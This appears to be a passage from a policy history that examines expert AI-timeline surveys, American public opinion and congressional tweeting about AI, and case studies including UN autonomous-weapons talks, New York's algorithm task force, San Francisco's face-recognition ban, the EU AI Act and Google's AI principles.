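Federal officials rarely wrote about public opinion on AI, but two common explanations for slow policy depend on what experts and voters thought. One is that experts placed the danger decades away, so officials could leave it to their successors. The other is that voters did not care, so politicians had little to gain by acting. Researchers surveyed both groups during the 2010s, and one researcher later counted what the public, Congress and a leading newspaper had published about AI.

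### Whom the first surveys reached

FHI ran an informal poll at its Winter Intelligence Conference on 16 January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 per cent. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks" by 2028, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2150. Answers for the 50 per cent date ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that such a machine was impossible. The median respondent also gave IBM's Watson a 64.5 per cent chance of winning *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", partly because the respondents had chosen to attend such a conference.

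For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed a wider sample of four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a less demanding milestone, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50 per cent chance | Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
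| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

People committed to building general AI were the most likely to reply and expected it soonest, which made the overall date earlier. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. The 2016 White House report quoted the overall date of 2040, although the date from the most cited authors alone was 2050.

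Respondents to other polls seemed more sceptical. Müller and Bostrom reprinted the results of a vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 per cent thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the main association of AI researchers. About two thirds of the 80 who answered put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and a quarter said it would never arrive. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat, but he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Many of his respondents could also have accepted Müller and Bostrom's forecast without changing their answers, because 2050 was more than 25 years away.

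Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had a better sample for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to take part. Respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents, but citation counts did not predict their forecasts.

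The team, which included Allan Dafoe, asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10 per cent chance within nine years, by 2025. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. GovAI reported that the study was the 16th most discussed research article of 2017, by one company's count of online mentions.

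### How the wording changed the dates

Grace's team asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50 per cent date was 122 years away, compared with 45 years for tasks. The two dates ought to be close, because jobs are made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

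The gap was still about 70 years when the team repeated the survey in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, could not explain it but suggested several possible causes. The question about all jobs followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular workers, which may have made respondents think harder about the obstacles. Some may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, though the survey told them to consider only whether the machines could exist. When asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in computing or mathematics.

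A subtler change to the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave dates for fixed probabilities, such as the year when the chance would reach 50 per cent, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as the chance within 20 years. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both. In 2023, people who supplied dates put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight.

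They produced the combined forecast in three steps:

1. Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability rose over time.
3. They averaged the curves.

If one researcher gives an 80 per cent chance by 2050 and another gives 20 per cent, averaging their forecasts produces 50 per cent, which neither of them believes. Müller and Bostrom took medians instead, which also affected the result. Their median date for an even chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few respondents named very remote dates.

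Estimates of the size of a risk can be even more sensitive to how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level catastrophe. When the form included examples of very unlikely events, the estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million.

### How the forecasts have moved

The table compares the main surveys. The last two used the same definition and method, so they are the easiest to compare.

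| Survey taken | Replies | What the machine could do | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 |
| 2012–2013 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | 2047 |

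The 2016 survey asked about a more capable machine, so its later date does not show that experts had grown more pessimistic about progress. Forecasts then barely moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which the 50 per cent date was 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change could have been due to chance. In 2022 Grace's survey gave 2060 again. An official who followed these surveys from 2017 until ChatGPT's release would have seen no sign that experts expected advanced AI much sooner than they had in 2016.

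The date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Grace's team ran the next survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had added researchers from four more conferences and journals, but people from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

Some forecasts for particular tasks were too early and others too late. In 2016 the researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in under six years, but in 2023 they still listed this as a future achievement. They expected AI to be able to write a high-school history essay that would earn good marks in about 2026, but ChatGPT could do so three years earlier.

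The newest large survey uses another definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Because these dates leave out the chance that it never happens, they make AI look a few years closer than the dates in the table do.

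AI came close to one of the panel's short-term forecasts within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI models could reliably finish software tasks that took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

Survey results still depend as much on who answers as on when they are asked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an open survey on AI in 2025 whose participants gave a median date of 2030 for machines that are better than people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. They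 predicted the year's AI test scores well, which is some evidence for their judgement over one year but much weaker evidence for their 2030 forecast.

Critics say Grace's surveys have a milder form of the same bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers objected to the wording of the 2023 questions and to the organisers' funding from groups linked to effective altruism. In *FAQ*, Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied that her methods were stronger than usual in this field, and that a larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for hers. A low response rate does not prove bias, and Grace's team checked for it and found no large effect. The funding is a reason to read the questions carefully, but it cannot account for the 13-year fall, since the same organisation ran both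 surveys with the same main question.

### Important, but not urgent

During the 2010s, most experts thought advanced AI was a long way off. A minister who read in 2017 that the chance of its arrival would not reach 50% for more than 40 years could reasonably have concluded that someone else would have to deal with it.

The same survey also gave a 10 per cent chance by 2025. Engineers commonly build defences against a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, or about 9 per cent over nine years. Governments do prepare for dangers about as likely as that, at least when they know what the danger looks like and what a defence would cost, but they knew neither about AI.

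The researchers also gave mixed advice. Grace's team showed them an argument by Stuart Russell that a very capable system might do exactly what people had asked for instead of what they wanted. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only 8 per cent thought it was more valuable. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one. By 2023 the share wanting a higher priority had risen to 70 per cent.

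Advanced AI seemed far off, which gave officials a fair excuse for not passing laws about it but a poor one for neglecting research, because many of the experts who gave distant dates also wanted more research on the risks. The surveys don't show that officials relied on these dates. The White House quoted one in 2016, but only alongside its own, more confident forecast.

### What Americans said when somebody asked

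Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the fullest early survey of American opinion, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, in January 2019. The polling company YouGov had surveyed 2,000 adults for them in June 2018. Eighty-two per cent agreed that people should manage robots and AI carefully. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41 per cent supported developing it and 22 per cent opposed it.

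No institution had the trust of a clear majority. Half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49 per cent had the same confidence in the US military. Technology companies ranked lower, and the federal government lower still. Facebook came last in the survey, which took place three months after the Cambridge Analytica news. These figures were awkward for a politician considering a new AI regulator, because the public wanted AI to be managed carefully but had little faith in the government to do it.

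The public expected advanced AI sooner than the experts did. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. More people expected the results to be bad than good, and 12 per cent expected them to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. If voters had acted on these beliefs, AI should have been a major election issue.

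It was not, and another of Zhang and Dafoe's questions suggests why. They gave each person a selection of 15 global risks, including cyber attacks, extreme weather and terrorism, and asked how likely each was within ten years and how much harm it would do. Harm from AI ranked near the bottom on both. People thought it would do about as much damage as a failure to address climate change, but was less likely to happen in that time.

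Public support for a policy is different from salience, which is how much the issue matters to people. Respondents can easily agree that AI needs careful management, since hardly anybody favours careless management. Pollsters measure salience with an open question, such as the one the polling company Gallup regularly asks about the most important problem facing the country. In the summer of 2018, the leading answers were immigration and poor government. A member of Congress risked very little by ignoring AI, even though most voters would have backed careful management.

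Zhang and Dafoe compared their result with a 2017 European Union survey, in which 88 per cent agreed with nearly the same statement. Opinion in the US and the EU was therefore similar. Broad support may have made a law easier to propose, but it cannot explain why the European Commission proposed a general AI law in 2021 and the US government did not.

Attitudes have changed less since then than the technology has. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. Two thirds thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. According to the AI Futures Project, participants in the 2025 forecasting survey, who follow AI closely, were about right on the models' test scores but overestimated how much AI would matter to the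 public.

### Five million tweets

Surveys show opinion at one moment and cannot show whether politicians notice when the public's interest rises. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) studied this with Twitter messages from January 2017 to December 2019. It used 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, taken only from each member's most popular account, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

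The congressional total comes to fewer than three tweets over three years for each of the 535 voting seats in Congress. Members posted about 1.1 million tweets altogether, and roughly one in 745 was about AI. More than half of the members who used Twitter never mentioned AI, and only 42 mentioned it ten times or more.

Schiff then used keyword lists to detect three issue frames: ethics ("bias", "privacy" or "trust"), innovation ("invest" or "productivity") and international competition ("China" or "arms race"). A message could count towards more than one frame, or none.

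| | Public tweets | Congressional tweets | *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 5,773 |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

(The newspaper's percentages are much higher mainly because an article has room for many more keywords than a tweet.)

By the end of 2019, members of Congress were far more likely than the public to raise ethics when they tweeted about AI. The share of their AI tweets on ethics had risen from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half, while the public's share had risen only from about 5 or 6 per cent to 8. The Twitter data does not fit the view, held by many campaigners, that an anxious public was trying to get the attention of politicians who only cared about growth.

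### When the public tweeted more

Schiff counted each group's messages by week to see whether the groups' attention moved together. He removed long-term trends because two unrelated series will look connected if both are rising. He then estimated how many more AI tweets Congress posted in weeks when the public posted unusually many. He measured "unusually many" in units of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a series varies.

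The next table shows the results for Congress. The p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Subject of the messages | Rise in congressional tweets with more public tweets | p-value | Rise with more *New York Times* articles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 22.4% | 0.003 | 13.1% | 0.024 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 | 18.0% | 0.012 |
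| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 | 13.6% | 0.079 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 | 3.7% | 0.736 |

In the other direction, an increase in congressional tweets was associated with only 2.4 per cent more public tweets. Schiff concluded that the public led Congress's attention to AI only in general or when people discussed its economic benefits. He found no special role for the public in drawing attention to ethics.

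The study did not detect an effect of public concern about ethics, but it might have missed a modest one. The estimates for innovation and ethics, 20.2 and 13.1 per cent, both have wide margins of error, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The keywords also worked less well for ethics. When Schiff checked 1,000 public tweets by hand, the list had missed 30 per cent of those about ethics but only 5 per cent of those about innovation, and errors of this kind tend to hide a real link.

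### Figures that do not add up

The 22.4 per cent is an increase of 1.49 tweets a week, across the whole of Congress, over a baseline of 6.66. Schiff describes that baseline as the weekly average, but 1,477 tweets over 157 weeks come to 9.4 a week. If 9.4 is the true average, the increase would be about 16 per cent. The number of weeks does not explain the gap, because another part of the study has 100,323 observations, exactly 639 members multiplied by 157 weeks. The *New York Times* baseline has a bigger gap, 18.56 articles a week against about 37, while the public's baseline matches its total. Schiff does not explain the differences.

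Two results in an appendix are also hard to reconcile. Using a different method, Schiff found that more tweeting by the public was associated with 1.1 extra AI tweets a week from all members of Congress combined, but 6.2 extra from the 306 members who used Twitter most. Both could be true only if the other members together posted about five fewer AI tweets a week, which is hard to believe because they seldom tweeted. The direction of the result is the same in every version, so it is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

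### Who tweets, and who leads

People who use the hashtag #AI are a poor sample of voters. Twitter's users were younger, better educated, more urban, more often male and probably more liberal than other Americans. The hashtag also attracts companies, consultants and conference organisers with something to sell, which may be why tweets mentioned innovation so much more often than ethics. Schiff argues in defence of the sample that these are also the sort of people who contact politicians and attend hearings. That makes them relevant to Congress, even though they don't represent the 82 per cent who wanted careful management.

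Schiff's main model also does not show whether the public or Congress moved first, because it links their AI tweets within the same week. When he left out the same week and looked only at public tweets from one to three weeks earlier, the link shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In a second model, however, which covered all three groups at once and allowed for delays, earlier public tweets accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's AI tweets.

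Even if one group had clearly tweeted about AI before the other, that would not show that it influenced the other. When President Trump signed his order on AI in February 2019, for instance, both the public and members of Congress had a reason to tweet about it, and whichever group did so first would have seemed to lead the other. Schiff acknowledged that his models left out such events.

The surveys and tweets fit a modest version of the claim that voters did not care about AI. Most Americans had an opinion about AI when pollsters asked, but few pressed their representatives about it, and Congress gave it little attention. Low salience would have made it easy for legislators to put off a general law. Governments still funded AI research without much public demand.

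Legislators could be persuaded, however. In a field experiment for his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) tested what would engage American state legislators in AI policy and found that stories worked as well as technical information.

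## Case studies: four attempts to turn concern into rules

Getting a legislator interested in AI is much easier than getting a rule adopted. In the 2010s, campaigners sought a ban on autonomous weapons, two American cities tried to control the software their own departments used, the European Union worked towards a general law on AI, and technology companies wrote rules for themselves. These attempts met obstacles at different stages, so they can be used to test explanations for why policy was slow.

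### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

In October 2012 human rights and disarmament organisations met in New York and formed what became the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The next month Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, published a report calling for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Two days later the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban such weapons. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013.

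Diplomats took up the subject quickly. In November 2013 governments agreed to discuss it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms that cause needless or indiscriminate harm. CCW members had also acted early in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies began using them in war.

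Informal meetings followed from 2014 to 2016. According to PAX (2019), a Dutch peace organisation, governments made the talks formal in December 2016 by creating a Group of Governmental Experts to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". ICT4Peace (2019), a Swiss foundation, counted seven meetings of diplomats on the subject by the end of March 2019.

The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision that all the others support. By 2020, Human Rights Watch had counted 30 countries that wanted a ban. The United States and Russia opposed a new treaty. American officials argued that the laws of war already covered these weapons and that more precise machines might spare civilians. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as machines that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed their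 makers' expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by supporting the ban.

The group's main product was a list of guiding principles, ten of them by the end of 2018. They included statements that the laws of war apply "fully to all weapons systems" and that people must keep responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The campaigner Ray Acheson (2019) recorded with some exasperation in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* that the August 2019 session lasted until 3.08 in the morning. That session produced an eleventh principle, on how people and machines should interact, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) welcomed. The treaty's members adopted all eleven that November.

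Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group, pointed out that a year's work had added one paragraph to the list of principles. It also noted that France and Germany were presenting the list as a political declaration, which they had been proposing since 2017 as an alternative to a treaty. The principles mostly restated existing law and created no new duty, but every major military power agreed to them, including the statement that commanders cannot shift responsibility to a machine.

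In 2021 the experts held three more sessions. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that they considered options ranging from a binding treaty to no new legal measures, and could not agree on conclusions. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern about the weapons, but its resolutions are not binding.

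The latest attempt to start negotiations came in November 2026, when Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked a CCW conference in Geneva to begin work on binding rules. Magnus Løvold (2026) followed the wording through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, with the support of a clear majority |
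| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

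Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account relies on what delegates told him in the corridors. But *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes the same result. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, while the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement".

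Rivalry between powerful states, under a consensus rule that lets any of them block a treaty, fits this record much better than neglect or the lack of a proposal. Governments have discussed the subject almost every year since 2014, and the campaign asked for a treaty from the start. The ban on blinding lasers shows that the consensus rule need not prevent a ban when no great power badly wants the weapon. Countries that favour a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

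### New York's task force

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the software that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties and direct police work. Residents had asked him about the results of such systems, and he could not answer. *Confronting Black Boxes*, an AI Now Institute report by Rashida Richardson (2019), is the most detailed history of the bill. Richardson had testified at the council's hearing, and most of her contributors wanted a stronger law, so the report is more reliable on dates and drafts than on motives.

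The bill became weaker as it went through the council:

1. Vacca's original text required agencies to publish the source code of their systems and let members of the public test them.
2. A draft from October or November told the mayor to list every system and its purpose, and to publish a plan for releasing technical information or explain what prevented it. It also created a task force.
3. The version of 7 December kept only the task force.

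City officials had objected that publishing code would make their systems less secure and help people game them. That is a fair objection to releasing a fraud detector's code, but a much weaker one to publishing a list of which systems exist. Even so, the council dropped the list as well as the code, and four days later it passed the bill by 47 votes to none.

In May 2018, the mayor appointed the members of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019). It had 17 members and three co-chairs, all volunteers with other jobs. They included Meredith Whittaker of AI Now; Solon Barocas, who had helped found the fairness workshops; and officials from the police, schools and other agencies whose software the task force was supposed to examine.

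The task force spent much of its first year on a definition. The law covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" that help an agency make decisions. The task force noted that, read literally, this could include a clerk adding up a column in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep the broad wording so that no harmful system escaped the law. Others thought a rule for every spreadsheet would be impossible to carry out and would distract the city from the systems that mattered. The members never agreed on a replacement, and instead proposed questions for ranking systems by priority, such as how complicated a system was and whether it could affect someone's liberty.

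The task force also struggled to get information. At a council hearing in April 2019, almost a year after the appointments, the co-chairs admitted that the task force had not reviewed any of the systems the city used, and that the city did not intend to give it a list of them. Some members considered real examples essential, while others worried about privacy, security and companies' trade secrets. After working out a procedure for legal review, the members eventually saw four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

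The final report, in November 2019, recommended that the city create a central body to write guidelines, collect information from agencies and check systems for unequal effects. Members could not agree on whether this body should have enforcement powers. On the day the report came out, the mayor ordered the creation of an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer.

The New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU 2020) complained that the report gave residents little information on how the city used its systems. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, a city spokesperson defended the work as the first of its kind in the country, with "an overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations". The members did reach a consensus, partly by leaving out whatever they disagreed about.

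The public put little pressure on them. The task force found that the communities it most wanted to hear from had more urgent problems, and that people engaged more when the conversation was about a policy area that affected them, such as housing. Two tenants from Brooklyn, for example, testified about their landlord's plan to install face recognition at the entrance to their building, but the task force had no power over private landlords.

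### San Francisco's ban

Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance in January 2019, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019). The board, the city's legislature, approved it by eight votes to one on 14 May and gave it a final reading a week later. This made San Francisco the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition.

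The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) defines face recognition as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" from the face. City departments may not obtain, keep, access or use it, or any information that comes from it. The ban exempts federally regulated parts of the airport and port, information that a department receives without asking for it, and the district attorney and sheriff if they certify in writing that they need a technology for an investigation. It does not apply to companies or residents. For other surveillance equipment, such as number-plate readers and crime-prediction software, the ordinance requires an impact report, a public hearing and the board's approval.

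Even this definition covered something nobody had meant to ban, the phones that many city employees could unlock with their faces. Before the end of the year, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended the wording to let departments keep the phones if employees did not use the feature. The correction took months and did not threaten the law. The San Francisco Administrative Code now exempts police cameras and drones from some of the approval rules, but it still contains the ban on face recognition.

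### Why the narrow rule passed

It helped that a policy entrepreneur, in Kingdon's sense, had a text ready. Brian Hofer, a paralegal who chaired neighbouring Oakland's privacy commission, had drafted the ordinance, according to The New York Times' *The Man Behind San Francisco’s Facial Recognition Ban Is Working on More* (2019). He had already helped with similar surveillance rules in six other places, the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress reported.

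San Francisco's supervisors had several reasons to take an interest in facial recognition in 2019. Researchers had shown that Amazon's face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and Microsoft, which sold similar products, was asking for regulation. Such calls had added momentum to the city's effort, according to a news report carried by the World Economic Forum (2019). *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's change of mind to an older incident. After a number-plate reader mistook Denise Green's car for a stolen one, six police officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint, and the city spent $500,000 settling her lawsuits. The plate reader did not use facial recognition, but its mistake gave the supervisors a concrete reason to distrust surveillance technology.

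The ban also placed little burden on the police, and technology companies lost only one potential customer. ABA Journal's *San Francisco supervisors vote to ban facial recognition technology by city agencies* reported that the city's police did not use face recognition and had stopped testing it in 2017. *WIRED* later reported that they had still been paying for a mugshot database with a face recognition feature, which they took apart after Peskin introduced the bill. A police representative estimated that the department would need two to four more employees to comply with the whole ordinance, according to the *Las Vegas Review-Journal*.

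Catherine Stefani, who cast the only vote against the ban, said the amendments had not answered her questions about public safety, according to VentureBeat (2019). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Mehrotra that good oversight could prevent abuse without a ban. But a ban has the practical advantage that a council can write one without knowing how any particular program works, whereas New York's task force could not design oversight without information that the agencies were reluctant to share.

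Detroit is a useful comparison because the rule proposed there was just as narrow. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the city's police had used face recognition since 2017 under a contract they obtained without the council's approval. In June 2020 the press reported that a false match had led them to arrest an innocent man, Robert Williams, in front of his family. That September residents urged the council to end the contract, and one of them, Tawana Petty, called the technology racially biased. The council voted six to three to extend the contract. Detroit had a clear definition, public opposition and a dramatic incident, but its police did not want to give up a tool they were already using.

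Cost did not always prevent regulation either. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a law New York City passed in 2021 that requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias every year and to tell applicants about them. The law put a new burden on private firms, and it regulated one kind of automated decision even though the city had been unable to define automated decisions in general.

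Narrow rules leave out a great deal. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) examined Seattle's 2017 surveillance law and efforts in five other cities. They found notable cases in which government employees did not recognise that a regulated technology relied on algorithms or machine learning. A city can therefore regulate some AI through surveillance rules without knowing how much AI it uses.

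### The European Union's path to a draft law

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. Its work led to a resolution that Parliament passed on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament asked for a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance for damage caused by robots. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually have the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against this last idea, arguing that it would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

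The resolution could not become law by itself, because only the European Commission can formally propose EU legislation. The Commission was more cautious. Its AI strategy of April 2018 called for more investment, help for workers and ethics guidelines, and in June the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group with 52 members to write the guidelines. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Its members included people from Google, IBM, SAP, Zalando and other companies, as well as from universities, trade unions and consumer groups.

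In April 2019, one member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* about an argument within the group. He and a colleague from Zalando had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people could no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable", and then industry representatives and others who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on removing the red lines altogether. The published text discussed citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns". Metzinger called the process ethics washing and pointed out that only four of the 52 members were ethicists.

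His account is one participant's, written in anger, but the change from "red lines" to "critical concerns" is documented. There is a case for the softer text, since a voluntary guideline cannot ban anything, and a list of prohibitions that half the group refused to sign would have had little influence. Metzinger himself thought the guidelines were the best available in the world and a platform to build on.

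The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, set seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. They also included a checklist that companies could try out. In June the same group published recommendations on policy and investment. It revived one of the red lines by urging governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals, and it also urged them to base regulation on the level of risk.

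Ursula von der Leyen became president of the European Commission in December 2019, having promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. The following February, the Commission instead published a white paper, a document that sets out options for consultation. It proposed binding requirements only for high-risk AI, which it defined as AI used in a sector where serious risks were likely and in a way that was itself risky. Health care met the first condition, for example, but software for booking hospital appointments would normally fail the second. A leaked draft had mentioned a ban of three to five years on face recognition in public places, but in the published version the Commission promised only a debate.

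More than 1,200 companies, organisations and individuals replied to the consultation. The Commission reported that 42 per cent wanted a new law on AI, 33 per cent thought existing laws might need changes, and 3 per cent considered existing laws sufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

On 21 April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI by use:

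- **Prohibited uses** included social scoring by public authorities, some forms of manipulation, and live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing children.
- **High-risk uses** included hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing. Providers would have to test their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and certify the system before selling it. In most cases they could do the certification themselves.
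- **Uses that could deceive people**, such as chatbots and faked video, needed a notice or label.
- **Everything else** had no new duties.

This structure reduced the problem that had held up New York. The draft defined AI so broadly that it included ordinary statistical methods, so critics could object that it covered simple software. But the draft would have imposed no duties on most software that met the definition, because the duties depended on what people used it for. The Commission could also borrow from existing EU product safety law, under which manufacturers of toys and machines already assessed their products and put a CE mark on them.

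The draft proposed banning social scoring by public authorities, two years after the experts had refused to call it a red line. It excluded military AI, which left autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

This history is the strongest evidence against the view that policy waited for generative AI. The Parliament voted before OpenAI had trained its first GPT model, and no disaster prompted the Commission to act. The EU had an institution whose job was to propose laws and a president who had made a public promise. It also had an economic motive, largely unrelated to fear of AI, because companies could not easily sell the same product across Europe if 27 countries each wrote their own rules.

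The process was hardly fast, since more than four years passed between the resolution and the draft, and a draft binds nobody.

### Google's principles and its ethics council

Companies could act without a vote. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and Google won a contract to help. Many employees first learned of the contract when the website Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google's managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to look at and was meant to save lives. At the start of June they told staff they would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

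A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles. They listed seven aims, including social benefit, safety and accountability, and four kinds of technology that Google would not build: those likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that went against international norms, and anything that violated international law or human rights. Google would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as training and computer security.

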